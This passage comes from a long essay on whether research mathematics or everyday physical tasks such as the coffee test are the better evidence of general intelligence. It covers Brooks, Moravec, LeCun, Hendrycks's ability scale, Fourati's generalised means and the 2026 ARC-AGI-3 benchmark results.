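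Minsky also explained why mathematics is an unusual kind of thinking. Mathematicians make each idea depend on as few others as possible, so a single mistake brings down the whole structure and they notice it at once. In everyday life, people connect each idea to many others, and when one way of understanding a problem fails, they switch to another. A finished proof therefore shows little about how well a system copes when its assumptions fail. The search for a proof may show more, since logic, in Minsky's view, was better for confirming and explaining results than for finding them.

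Brooks concluded from the same failures that anyone building an intelligent system must base its internal representations on the physical world, through sensors and motors, and that typed input and output were not enough. He called this the "physical grounding hypothesis". He also thought robots needed few internal descriptions, because "the world is its own best model". He reasoned that the world is always up to date and contains every detail, so a robot only has to look at it often enough.

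His group's robot Herbert wandered around offices and took empty drink cans from people's desks. The parts of its control system did not communicate with each other. When the arm's programs detected that the wheels had stopped, they began to search for a can, and the hand closed whenever something came between its fingers. If a person handed Herbert a can, it carried on as if it had found the can itself.

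Brooks also criticised AI researchers for testing generality by picking the most obscure case they could think of and showing that their program could solve it, a habit he called "puzzlitis". He wanted them to use problems that arise naturally as a machine moves about in the world. This is a fair criticism of judging generality by hard puzzles, but he aimed it at toy problems that researchers had invented, which are unlike the famous open problems of mathematics. He also argued that it would be unfair to call an elephant unintelligent because it doesn't play chess, and the same reasoning applies to a theorem-prover that can't do physical tasks.

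Three years later, Brooks and Stein (1993), in *Building Brains for Bodies*, announced a robot with vision, hearing and hands that would learn to think by progressing from bodily experience to increasingly abstract tasks. Brooks has not given up the idea. Wladawsky-Berger (2026) reports that Brooks recently republished a 2011 essay arguing for embodied intelligence.

In 1990 Brooks wrote that the physical grounding hypothesis was empirical, so evidence could show it to be false. The evidence since then has mostly gone against it as a claim about how to reach abstract thought. AI systems reached research mathematics through text, with the typed input and output he had dismissed, and no robot has reached it by working up from its senses. Denying that these systems are intelligent at all would save the hypothesis, but it would then no longer be an empirical claim. The hypothesis has done much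 better as a claim about what robots need to move competently through a room. Brooks's evidence at the time was that his robots outperformed mobile robots that relied on symbolic descriptions.

### The coffee test and the Total Turing Test

The best-known physical test of AGI, making a cup of coffee, began as a prediction in 2007, when Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak told a Brazilian magazine that "we never will see a robot that makes a cup of coffee". Charcoal Design's *An Unachievable Goal?* (2007) quotes the interview at length. Wozniak argued that a person making coffee draws on 10 or 20 years of learning, including how to walk through a house, open doors, turn back after a wrong turn and recognise a coffee machine. He also said that a pet is smarter than any computer, and LeCun made a similar comparison with his house cat 19 years later.

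At a workshop organised by Ben Goertzel and Itamar Arel at the University of Tennessee, a participant turned the prediction into a test. Foresight Institute's *AGI Roadmap meeting* gives the rules. A robot starts at the front door of an ordinary home, with no map of the house, and the owner has no connection with its makers. It has to knock, explain itself, find the kitchen, the coffee and the equipment, make the coffee to the owner's taste and serve it in another room. It may ask questions, but nobody may help it physically.

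Someone who writes an exam question has already decided what the problem is and which facts matter. The coffee test is meant to detect whether a system can do this for itself. The robot has to discover, without being told, that the filter papers have run out, decide whether this matters, and coordinate sight, speech, planning and movement while the owner waits.

The blogger at Charcoal Design raised an objection that still applies: a robot does not have to learn as a child does, because engineers can build the skills in. Deep Blue beat Kasparov with knowledge that its programmers had supplied. The Foresight Institute answered that programming a robot for every kitchen, container and coffeemaker would cost too much. It would be cheaper to put a coffeemaker inside the robot, so the only sensible way to pass is to build a machine that can learn any similar chore. That argument was reasonable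 when engineers had to program each skill by hand, but it is weaker if a company can record coffee-making in thousands of kitchens and train a robot on the recordings. Such a robot might pass and still be unable to make toast. Testers could prevent this by choosing the chore on the day of the test.

Testers could check whether the robot's hands caused a failure by having a person operate the same robot remotely. If the person can make the coffee, the hands are good enough.

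The article compares the robot with a ten-year-old who has had about a week of practice in different homes. This is a lower standard than the one Wozniak later set when, according to Assembly Magazine, he challenged inventors to build a robot that could walk into his house and brew a perfect cup of coffee.

Making coffee is only one chore. Foresight Institute's *robo habilis* treats it as a special case of the "employment test" that the AI researcher Nils Nilsson proposed in 2005, which measures progress by the fraction of ordinary human jobs that machines can do acceptably. Nilsson's sample of jobs included dishwashers, roofers' helpers and home health aides, but also paralegals, programmers and geographers, so a machine would need both manual and verbal skills to do well.

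Around 1990, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad proposed the most demanding physical test, the Total Turing Test. To pass, a machine has to converse like a person and also do everything else that people can do with objects and with one another, so well that nobody could tell it from a human by its behaviour. Harnad worried that a written test might not reveal whether a machine had connected its words to the things they stand for. The machine could be like someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese, who would go from one unknown symbol to another without learning what any of them meant. A machine that talks about cups and also finds, fills and washes them has connected the word to the things.

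A machine that passed the Total Turing Test would almost certainly have general intelligence, since the test demands nearly everything that people do. But Stephen Hawking would have failed it for most of his life, so passing cannot be necessary for general intelligence. The test is also of little use for comparing today's systems, because they all fail it. The connection between words and things is easier to test separately. For example, a system without hands can show that it has made part of that connection by picking out the chipped cup in a photograph.

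### LeCun's argument from continuous signals

LeCun has a more technical explanation of why machines handle text better than physical tasks. In *Learning Abstractions* (2026), a conversation with James Manyika of Google, he notes that language models learn by predicting the next word in a text. Nobody can predict it exactly, but the number of possible words is finite, so a model can give each one a probability. Mathematics and computer code are also sequences of symbols from a finite set. A camera, however, produces a continuous, noisy signal with a huge number of dimensions, and LeCun says that no one knows how to represent a useful probability distribution over everything the next frame of a video might show.

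To take an invented example, a language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 words has to produce 100,000 probabilities at each step, while a small colour image of 256 by 256 pixels, with 256 levels for each of three colours, has about 10^473,000 possible versions. Comparing a whole image with a single word is not quite fair, because a novel of 95,000 words drawn from the same vocabulary has about as many possible versions as the image, and language models produce text one word at a time. Engineers can also cut video into small pieces and predict those one at a time, but LeCun says that people have tried this and that it doesn't work very well, because most of the detail in a video is unpredictable and irrelevant. A robot pouring coffee has to predict where the liquid will go, but it can ignore the exact pattern of light on the surface.

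His remedy is to predict only what matters. Scientists do this when they calculate the pressure of a gas from its temperature and volume without following each molecule. In the design he favours, the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), one part of a neural network reduces camera images to a simpler description, and another part predicts how that description will change. Training can fail if the first part learns to give the same description of everything, because the second part's predictions are then easy to make but useless.

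Prediction of this kind would give a machine what LeCun calls a world model. If s(t) is the state of the world at time t and a(t) is an action, a world model is a function f that predicts the next state:

s(t+1) = f(s(t), a(t)).

To plan, the machine tries sequences of actions inside the model and looks for one that ends in the goal state, such as a full cup on the table. It can do this in situations it has never encountered, as people do. LeCun thinks a pure language model cannot do this, because it produces each word in turn without searching for the sequence that best reaches a goal. He accepts that some systems now generate many answers and select the best, but calls this a very primitive form of search.

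That form of search, however primitive, was enough to solve famous open problems later in the year. LeCun's own account helps explain why. He points out that a computer can run a program or check a proof, so developers can design a system to rate its own attempts, whereas most other outputs need a human judge. He also notes that symbolic integration, which science fiction writers once used to show that a robot was intelligent, turned out to be hard for people but not for computers. If discrete symbols and automatic checks make mathematics easy for machines, a proof is weaker evidence of general intelligence.

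LeCun is less convincing if he means that predicting physical consequences is the core of intelligence. Planning requires some idea of what will happen next, whether in a negotiation or a kitchen, but a mathematician who decides whether an approach is worth a month's work is also predicting consequences. An AI system that finds long proofs may be able to predict consequences where the rules are exact but not when it has to handle wet plates. Its failure in the kitchen would then show a limit on where it can apply that ability, which still counts against its generality.

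### Whether AGI requires a body

Someone can prefer physical tests and still believe that a machine without a body could become generally intelligent. LeCun's argument allows for this, since a system might learn a world model by watching videos. He describes eight-month-old babies who repeatedly throw toys off a highchair to see whether they all fall, but he uses the example to argue that learners should test uncertain predictions. Tan and Jaiswal (2023) note in *The Path to AGI Goes through Embodiment* that his earlier work on world models hardly mentions bodies.

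Tan and Jaiswal do hold the stronger view that AGI cannot emerge without a body, though they accept that many separate intellectual abilities don't need one. They argue that even abstract planning depends on physical facts. A route is feasible only if the ceiling is high enough and the floor can bear the weight, and no plan can list every such condition in advance. They also argue that language gives only one interpretation of reality. Any explanation of why a banana is ripe enough to eat eventually rests on the experience of people who have eaten bananas of that colour.

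The banana example shows that somebody needed a body to get the knowledge, but not that everyone who uses it needs one. People learn from others which mushrooms are poisonous without eating them. The point about planning is better, because unlisted conditions do make plans fail. But a system could learn about ceilings from photographs, or ask someone to measure.

Experiments on human thinking leave the same gap. Robohub's *why intelligence requires both body and brain* reports that experienced Tetris players rotate the falling shapes on the screen to see where they fit, which is faster than rotating them in imagination. People evidently use the world to help them think. But a language model without limbs also moves work outside itself when it writes out intermediate steps or runs a short program.

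Whether any evidence could refute Tan and Jaiswal's claim that AGI requires a body depends on how they define their terms. They define AGI as matching humans across diverse tasks and a broad range of environments. If those must include physical environments, a system without a body fails by definition, and no experiment could refute the claim. The claim is testable if it means that a system needs a body to acquire general intelligence. Suppose developers trained a system without any body and then connected it to a robot it had never controlled. If it could handle unfamiliar kitchens after about as much practice as a ten-year-old needs, the claim would be wrong. If the system instead reliably guided a human helper through unfamiliar chores, that would be weaker evidence against the claim. Proving a famous conjecture would not refute it, because Tan and Jaiswal already accept that a system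 without a body can have separate abilities. A system trained in a simulated house would not be a counterexample either, because their definition of embodiment includes virtual environments.

Because no test of AGI is generally accepted, they also expect most discerning researchers to remain unconvinced until a system has controlled a robot successfully in uncontrolled surroundings for a long time. This could be true even if general intelligence doesn't require a body. Chen and three colleagues are already convinced without any robot, but they are only a small group.

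### Narayanan's objections

Narayanan, a computer scientist, thinks that Moravec's paradox is neither true nor useful. He says nobody has tested it. To do so, researchers would need to sample tasks, measure how hard each is for people and for AI, and check whether the tasks that are harder for people tend to be easier for AI. They would have to decide which tasks to sample, and Narayanan argues that AI researchers consider only the tasks that interest them.

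| | Easy for AI | Hard for AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy for people** | Judging how bright an image is; playing tic-tac-toe | Playing soccer |
| **Hard for people** | Searching the web | Predicting hit songs or stock prices; reading undeciphered scripts |

Researchers pay attention to soccer, which is easy for people and hard for machines, because people show that it can be done. They pay attention to web search, which is hard for people and easy for machines, because it is so useful. They ignore tasks that are easy for both and tend to avoid tasks that are too hard for both. Anyone who looks only at tasks like soccer and web search will conclude that what is hard for people is easy for machines, and vice versa, even if there is no such pattern among tasks in general.

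This is a good objection to treating the paradox as a law. It is a weaker objection to the case for physical tests, which requires only that some tasks almost every person can do remain hard for machines. One well-chosen task in the top right of the table would be enough to show this. The objection also doesn't refute Minsky's more modest point, because we would expect tasks in all four cells if human effort is a poor guide to how much machinery a task requires.

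How hard a task is for AI can also change. People used to cite computer vision as an example of Moravec's paradox, but they stopped after deep learning suddenly improved object recognition around 2012. Narayanan points out that most of the scientific ideas behind that improvement dated from the 1980s, before Moravec's book came out. He concludes that robotics could have an equally sudden breakthrough, and that relying on the paradox to rule one out is false comfort.

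Moravec thought that machines were bad at perception largely because computers were too slow, and he expected them to catch up. Moravec (1998) recalled that *Mind Children* had forecast humanlike performance on ten-thousand-dollar computers within forty years, or by 2028. Narayanan himself says that the advance in vision had to wait until researchers used graphics chips, which supplied the missing speed. So the breakthrough removed one of Moravec's examples but fitted his explanation. Robotics fits it less well. A single graphics card can now do more than the ten trillion calculations a second that Moravec estimated for the whole brain, yet robots still struggle in unfamiliar kitchens. Either his estimate was much too low or speed was not the main obstacle.

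Narayanan also denies that reasoning is easy for AI. Moravec had in mind programs such as STRIPS, which planned how to stack blocks by following explicit rules. Such programs worked in closed domains like chess but failed elsewhere, because reasoning about the real world takes common sense. Narayanan suggests that abstract reasoning may not be a separate skill that a machine could learn without the older abilities it depends on. He wrote that AI reasoning able to replace human expertise in open-ended fields, such as law or scientific research, was "still very much unsolved".

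That is no longer true of mathematics as it stands. The 2026 proofs came in a field far more open than chess. They support Moravec's view that machines can master abstract reasoning before they master movement. In 1991 he expected reasoning programs to be "quite superhuman" in about 40 years, and in mathematics his forecast looks slightly cautious. The proofs don't settle whether abstract reasoning can exist without the older abilities, because today's systems learned from text written by people who had them.

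Narayanan also suggested that AI reasoning might be limited by a shortage of verifiers, meaning quick and accurate ways to tell a good answer from a bad one, and this suggestion has held up better. A program can play millions of games of chess and learn from each result, but nobody can mark millions of legal arguments. Mathematics is like chess because it has proof checkers, so he should have expected AI to succeed there, and that success is little reason to think that law will follow. A robot learning to tidy kitchens has much the same problem as a program learning law, since each attempt takes minutes and someone has to judge whether the kitchen is tidy. If verifiers are what matter, mathematics differs from housework because its results are easier to check, not because it can be done without a body.

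## The case that both are signs and neither is enough

Many people accept both a famous proof and a tidied kitchen as evidence of general intelligence but think that neither is enough. Some see general intelligence as a profile of many abilities, of which research mathematics and housework are at most two. Others see it as the ability to learn new skills efficiently, so an achievement means little until we know how much preparation it took.

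### A profile of ten abilities

In October 2025 Hendrycks and colleagues published a scale that turns such a profile into a single score. They define AGI as an AI that thinks at least as well as a well-educated adult, across as wide a range. Their list of abilities comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) model, which psychologists derived from more than a century of statistical work on human test scores. The model's bottom layer contains dozens of narrow abilities, such as remembering which words were paired. The middle layer groups these into broad abilities, such as reasoning and working memory. The top layer is g, the common factor that statisticians extract from the positive correlations among people's scores on different mental tests. Almost all the major intelligence tests that clinicians give to one person at a time now follow the model, openly or implicitly.

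Hendrycks and colleagues chose ten broad abilities, made each worth 10 points out of 100, and adapted human tests to measure them. They then scored two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025.

| Ability | What it covers | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Comprehension, composition, usage | 6 | 10 |
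| Mathematics | Arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability, calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Deduction, induction, planning, adapting to feedback | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding and updating words, sounds and images | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Keeping new facts, events and procedures | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling fluently without making things up | 4 | 4 |
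| Visual processing | Recognising, producing and reasoning about images | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm, music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Reading, reacting, simple sums | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

Neither research mathematics nor housework is in the table. The mathematics tests stop at calculus, and GPT-5 already had full marks in 2025, so the famous proofs of 2026 could not have added any points. Hendrycks and colleagues wanted to measure abilities that well-educated people commonly have, not the combined talents of all experts. They also left out motor skills and touch, so the closest the scale comes to testing manual skill is measuring how quickly and accurately a system moves a pointer, such as a virtual mouse.

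The scale covers much of the thinking behind both research mathematics and everyday physical tasks. Its sample questions include what happens if you drop a glass bottle on concrete and whether making a sandwich takes longer than baking bread. It also tests planning, remembering a location, and spotting what is wrong in a picture, all of which a robot would need in an unfamiliar kitchen. Its tests of deduction and induction are just as relevant to a mathematician. Someone who accepts the scale can therefore treat a proof or a clean kitchen as indirect evidence about several of the abilities in the table. But a proof is almost no evidence of whether the system can follow speech, and cleaning a kitchen once doesn't show that the robot will remember where the cups are the next day.

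Giving no credit above the level of an educated adult makes sense for deciding whether a system has reached human level in every area, but it is a poor way to compare two systems that have not. A system that can barely pass a calculus exam would get the same 10 points as one that can prove the Riemann hypothesis.

### Why one ability is a sign of others

Reynolds (2025) argues in *From Checklists to Clusters* that general intelligence is what philosophers of science call a homeostatic property cluster, a set of properties that usually occur together because causal mechanisms keep them together. This would explain why having one ability should be evidence of the rest, which a list of abilities doesn't explain. Reynolds's main example is a biological species. Its members share anatomy and behaviour because they share ancestors and breed with one another, but an animal born without one of the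 typical features still belongs to the species.

On this account, a paralysed person clearly has general intelligence despite lacking one typical ability, while a calculator has one ability without the rest of the cluster. One ability is still good evidence of the others wherever the mechanisms that link them are present. In people, these include brain development, schooling and habits of checking one's own thinking. A stranger who proves a theorem almost certainly also learned, while growing up, how to find a cup in a cupboard. Developers train AI systems very differently, and it is an open question which abilities that training links. A proof by a machine is therefore weaker evidence of its other abilities than the same proof by a stranger.

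Reynolds also objects to giving every ability the same 10 points. A system that scored 90% for speed and nothing for storing memories would earn 9 points, as many as one that scored 90% for knowledge and nothing for speed. He thinks the first system lacks something essential because it cannot build on experience, whereas a slow system can still learn. He would give more weight to an ability that is central, meaning that others depend on it or collapse when it weakens.

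Research mathematics and housework would both get little weight by that standard. A mathematician who could no longer find new proofs, or a cook who lost the use of both hands, would keep most of their other abilities. That is a reason to give both skills few points in a total. They are still useful signs, because a system can hardly succeed at either without several of the more central abilities.

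The weights that Reynolds proposes do not fix the problem he complains about. He bases them, as an illustration, on how strongly each ability correlates with g in people and on his own judgement of which abilities the others depend on. Reasoning gets 14%, mathematics and knowledge 13% each, and long-term memory storage only 7%, less than it had under equal weights. Applying these weights to the scores in the table raises GPT-5's total from 57% to about 64%, although its storage score is still zero. Reynolds presents the weights as a starting point and wants laboratories to publish both the equal-weight and the reweighted totals. Still, the result shows that correlations among people are a doubtful guide here. Hardly any healthy adult is unable to store new memories, so human test scores cannot show how much that inability would matter.

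He also complains that testers measure each ability only once. A model might score 70% on reasoning problems today and 30% on similar ones tomorrow, after its developers have cleared the earlier conversation. He proposes measuring whether a system keeps what someone has taught it, whether it corrects its own mistakes over repeated attempts, and whether its pattern of strengths survives a change in conditions. To measure the last, testers would repeat all the tests under altered conditions, correlate the new scores with the old ones, average the correlations to get r, and report (1 + r)/2. A system whose pattern never changed would score 1, and one whose pattern was scrambled at random would score about 0.5. The index would not detect a uniform decline, since a system whose scores all fell by half would keep the same pattern and still score 1.

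A published proof remains correct forever, but it shows only that an AI system succeeded once, under conditions its developers chose. A chore is easier to repeat as a test, because testers can bring the robot back a week later, move the kettle and see what it has retained.

### Combining uneven scores

Any total also depends on how far strength in one ability may make up for weakness in another. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, shows how much difference this makes. He replaces the ordinary average with the generalised mean. If a system has n scores s_1 to s_n, then

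AGI_p = ((1/n) Σ s_i^p)^(1/p).

The number p controls how much a high score can compensate for a low one. At p = 1, the formula gives the arithmetic mean, or ordinary average, which Hendrycks and colleagues use, and a point gained on any score counts the same. As p falls, low scores pull the total down more. The formula is undefined at p = 0, but its result approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0. At p = −1 it gives the harmonic mean, and as p goes towards minus infinity the result approaches the lowest score.

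Suppose a system scores 100 in mathematics and 20 in physical tasks.

| p | Kind of mean | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Arithmetic | (100 + 20) / 2 | 60 |
| 0 | Geometric | √(100 × 20) | 44.7 |
| −1 | Harmonic | 2 / (1/100 + 1/20) | 33.3 |
| towards −∞ | Lowest score | | 20 |

A system that scored 60 in both mathematics and physical tasks would get 60 in every row. The choice of p alone determines whether the mathematical specialist rates as equal to that system or little more than half as good.

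The right way to combine the scores depends on what people want the system to do. Suppose the scores are success rates. If half of all jobs are purely mathematical and half purely physical, the specialist succeeds at 60% of them, which is the arithmetic mean. If instead every job has one step of each kind and fails when either step fails, the specialist succeeds at only 20%. A system that succeeded at 44.7% of each kind of step would do equally well, since 0.447 × 0.447 ≈ 0.2, so the geometric mean is the fair summary. If the scores are speeds, the harmonic mean is correct. A job with 100 units of each kind of work would take the specialist one hour for the mathematics and five for the physical work, an average of 33.3 units an hour. The lowest score determines whether the system has reached a given level in everything.

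Therefore, no value of p is correct for general intelligence as such. The choice of abilities can matter even more than the choice of p. If the list omits physical tasks, as Hendrycks and colleagues' list does, the specialist scores 100 whatever p is.

Fourati prefers low values of p to the ordinary average because he thinks abilities depend on one another, as reasoning depends on working memory, so the weakest limits the whole. He averages AGI_p over every p from −1 to 1, which gives GPT-5 24% and GPT-4 7%, compared with ordinary averages of 58% and 27% (Hendrycks and colleagues give GPT-5 57%). But the table by Hendrycks and colleagues fits his argument poorly. GPT-5 has full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing but zero for long-term memory storage, so that weakness evidently did not hold those two abilities back.

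The low totals also depend heavily on a technical choice. A single zero would make the geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces it with a tiny positive number, which gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16%. If he had used one percentage point instead, the result would have been about 39%. He also considers a hypothetical successor that differs from GPT-5 only in scoring 30% for memory storage. Its ordinary average is three points higher, but its geometric mean rises to roughly 55%. The stricter means are useful for finding the weakness that most needs attention, but they are too sensitive to how testers distinguish "almost none" from "none" to be good measures of a system's progress.

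### Intelligence as efficient learning

A profile records what a system can do at the time of the test. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet argued that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence, because developers can produce almost any level of skill with enough built-in knowledge or training data. He defined a system's intelligence as how efficiently it acquires skills across a range of tasks, relative to its built-in knowledge, its experience and the difficulty of generalising.

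Priors are whatever the system has before it begins to learn, such as rules its makers programmed in or instincts that evolution supplied. Experience is what it meets in training and practice. Generalisation difficulty is roughly how much the test demands beyond what that experience has prepared it for. If we leave out several weights, each task contributes

generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience).

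Two systems could play a new card game so equally well that a spectator could not tell them apart, yet have very different intelligence scores. Suppose that, in arbitrary units, generalisation difficulty is 10 and priors are 5 for both, but one needed 5 units of experience and the other 995. Dividing difficulty by the sum of priors and experience gives scores of 1 and 0.01. The real gap would be wider, because so much practice leaves few surprises and so lowers the generalisation difficulty for the second system. LeCun's comparison of teenage drivers with self-driving cars rests on the same idea.

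Chollet built a series of tests, ARC-AGI, to put the definition into practice. In the first two versions the solver sees a few coloured grids before and after some change, works out the rule and applies it to a new grid. The puzzles use no language and need only what Chollet calls core knowledge, such as the idea that objects persist and can be counted. Developers found that preparing for the puzzles helped a great deal, though the hope had been that nobody could. The winners of the 2025 contest used hundreds of thousands of synthetic puzzles to reach 24% on ARC-AGI-2.

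Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that the best contest entry a year later scored 91.25%, and that a network with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, reached 35.69% on the public leaderboard. That network is tiny by 2026 standards, and nobody would call it generally intelligent. If a narrow system can score that well, a middling score on ARC-AGI-2 is weak evidence of general intelligence. Fourati had noted that the most powerful version of GPT-5 scored 18% on ARC-AGI-2, close to the 24% from his own measure, and took the match as support for his measure. By July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 90.4%, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). Either AI abilities had become far less uneven within a year, or the earlier match was a coincidence.

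### The ARC-AGI-3 results

ARC-AGI-3, which Chollet (2026) introduced in March, replaces the puzzles with small turn-based games that have no instructions. The player has to find out what the controls do, guess what counts as winning, predict the effects of moves and plan a route to the goal. People could solve every game, and the best AI systems scored below 1%.

People could solve every game, but not everyone who tried a game finished it. *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, lists results for each game. Nine of 13 players finished every level of one game, but only two of 12 finished every level of another. The foundation recruited about 500 members of the public without regard to their skill at puzzles. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the players who completed it, so an AI system has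 to match successful players rather than average ones.

Scores rose from almost nothing to the maximum within nine months.

| Date (2026) | System | Standard set-up | With the developer's memory features |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Best models | below 1% | |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 30.2% | |
| Late July | GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 7.8% | 38.3%, public games only |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
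| 4 December | Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| 4 December | GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 70.3% | 100% |
| 4 December | Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 81.2% | |

The two columns of scores come from harnesses that differ in what they let the model remember. A harness is the software that shows a model the game and passes on its moves. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the standard harness carries forward only the notes the model writes. The other harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. In *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, Constantin (2026) treats this difference as a reason to discount the 99.9% score.

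The harness that preserves the model's reasoning adds no information about the games, though. It only spares the model from reconstructing its thinking after every move, which no human player has to do. Judging by ARC Prize's own figures, memory seems to have been the main obstacle. Under the standard harness, GPT-6 Astra scored between 17.5% and 62.7%, depending on how much reasoning effort the testers allowed. When it kept its reasoning, it scored at least 96.7% at every setting. ARC Prize maintains that a future AGI should manage with notes alone. That is reasonable, but failing to do so would show a weakness of memory, not an inability to learn the rules of a new game.

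Success also doesn't require a giant model with a secret set-up. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that scored 75.56% on the contest's public leaderboard with an openly available model, a single graphics card and no internet connection. It tried short bursts of moves and recorded confirmed rules and rejected guesses in files it could consult later. The model's weights didn't change, so within each game the system learned only through its files and its current context.

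Chollet's definition is about efficiency. With its reasoning preserved, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. This surprised the foundation's staff, who had expected AI systems to need many more actions than people even when they won.

This is efficiency within the game, which is only part of what Chollet's formula covers. Its "experience" term also includes everything the model met in training, which for a large language model is far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. Some of that training may have been quite specific. The Decoder, a technology news site, noted that Anthropic had not explained the jump in Claude Opus 5's score and said targeted training data was a plausible cause. Human players also bring decades of experience and whatever evolution gave them, and nobody knows how to measure these in the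 same units as a training run. Counting actions is a practical substitute, but it leaves out what people and models bring to the game, which is the hardest part of the definition to measure.

ARC Prize does not call GPT-6 Astra an AGI. When it launched the games, it said that top scores would not prove AGI, and it points out that the games, unlike the real world, have fixed rules and definite goals. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, agrees that the result is impressive but not proof of AGI. Marcus, a co-author of the Hendrycks scale, expects the model to do best where someone can verify the answer and to have many problems with open-ended real-world tasks.

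The way GPT-6 Astra played somewhat supports that expectation. For each game, it invented a shorthand to record where objects were, how they interacted and which moves to make in which order. It then planned in that shorthand, in effect turning an unfamiliar game into a small formal system. This method is powerful and fairly general, but it works best when the rules never vary and a few symbols capture everything that matters. A kitchen with a sticky drawer and a half-rinsed pan is harder to describe in such a shorthand.

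### Whether an open problem is new in Chollet's sense

Nobody knows the answer to an open research problem when the system begins, but finding it may take a skill the system has already practised a great deal. Chollet asks how new a task is to the system that attempts it. Every serious game of chess soon reaches a position that has never occurred before, and we don't say that the players have acquired a new skill each time. Language models have had a lot of preparation for proving theorems, from published mathematics and often from training on problems with answers that a computer can check.

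Some problems defeat every known technique, so the solver has to invent a definition, find out how it behaves and drop it if it leads nowhere. This is the kind of learning the games are supposed to test. In Chollet's formula, solving a famous conjecture gives a large numerator, because the solution lies far from anything in the literature, and a large denominator, because the training was so extensive. Nobody can measure either well enough to know the ratio.

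The cost of each solution does not settle whether solving open problems is a fair measure of general intelligence, because it reflects the effort of using a skill but not of acquiring it. In October 2026 OpenAI released results on 372 of about 4,000 open problems that it had given to a model. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that each result took on average the equivalent of three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro use, and very roughly estimate the cost at $100 to $1,000, which is very cheap by human standards.

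GPT-5.6 Sol shows that a model can solve an open problem and still do poorly at unfamiliar games. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI says that the model had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem about whether certain networks always contain a set of loops that together use each link exactly twice. Yet it scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI blamed the standard harness, which, as The Decoder explains, discarded the model's reasoning after each action. With that reasoning preserved, the model still scored only 38.3% on the public games. The harness accounted for part of the low score, but the model was also much worse than successful human players at working out a simple game.

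That gap closed within weeks, when OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announced a single model that had helped to solve open problems, scored 98% on the hardest tier of a benchmark of research-level mathematics, and reached 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3. According to Faisal, the ARC Prize team thinks that the famous proofs of 2026 and the ARC-AGI-3 games draw on the same abilities: finding goals, planning, remembering and exploring. If so, a proof is evidence of more than mathematical talent, but the games add less evidence for someone who already knows about the proofs, because the two are not independent.

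Everyday physical tasks are no better as tests under Chollet's definition, since a new kitchen may hold few surprises for a robot trained in thousands of others. People also bring large advantages to housework, including the evolved skills Moravec described and, for LeCun's ten-year-old, a decade of practice. Chollet's formula gives less credit for skill that comes from priors and experience, so a child's skill at clearing a table shows less intelligence than a comparison with a clumsy robot suggests. A chore would test learning well if it involved something neither the robot nor its makers had prepared for, such as an unfamiliar tool that the owner demonstrates once.

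A comparable test in mathematics would give a system a newly invented set of objects and rules, with no literature to draw on, and measure how much it had to explore before it could prove anything interesting. ARC Prize is moving in a similar direction with ARC-AGI-4, which it plans to launch in early 2027 with tasks that require new ideas, not just known ones.

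## The case that there is no single general intelligence to measure

Chollet and Hendrycks disagree about how to measure general intelligence, but both assume that people have at least some of it. A more radical view is that people are specialists too, so it makes no sense to ask whether a machine has matched our generality by proving theorems or doing chores.

### Humans as specialists

LeCun has long disliked the term AGI. While still at Meta, he told a Paris audience that it was a misnomer because human intelligence is "actually quite specialized" (Language Log, *AMI not AGI?*). He later developed this objection into an argument in a paper with Goldfeder and colleagues.

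People call humans general for two reasons. An educated adult can already plan, walk, handle small objects and think abstractly, and humans as a species can train for almost any specialty, from plumbing to advanced mathematics. Goldfeder and colleagues consider both reasons circular, because people draw up the list of tasks from what humans do and then find that humans do well on it. Evolution fitted us for physical survival, and we overlook tasks outside that range, such as navigating by echolocation, because we can't do them. Even Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player ever, plays far worse than a program that is fairly easy to write, so they conclude that he is good at chess only by human standards.

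The chess example replaces a human standard with a computer standard that is no more absolute. The circularity objection also applies only to people who claim that humans are general in some absolute sense. A definition can openly use humans as its standard without implying that they are the ideal, much as horsepower uses the horse to rate engines.

Goldfeder and colleagues also cite the "no free lunch" theorem, which concerns performance averaged over every possible problem. Suppose a program has seen the digits 000 and has to predict the next one, which must be 0 or 1. The full string is either 0000 or 0001, so a program that predicts 0 is right in one case and a program that predicts 1 is right in the other. If every string counts equally, no method of prediction beats any other. The theorem therefore rules out a learner that is best at everything. But the average gives patternless problems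 the same weight as all the others, and few people would count a failure to predict coin tosses against a system's generality.

### The dispute between LeCun and Hassabis

In December 2025 LeCun said on a podcast that "there is no such thing as general intelligence" and that our generality is an illusion. He gave the example of chess, saying humans "suck" at it because we lack the memory to explore enough sequences of moves. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports his remarks and the public reply from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who called LeCun "just plain incorrect".

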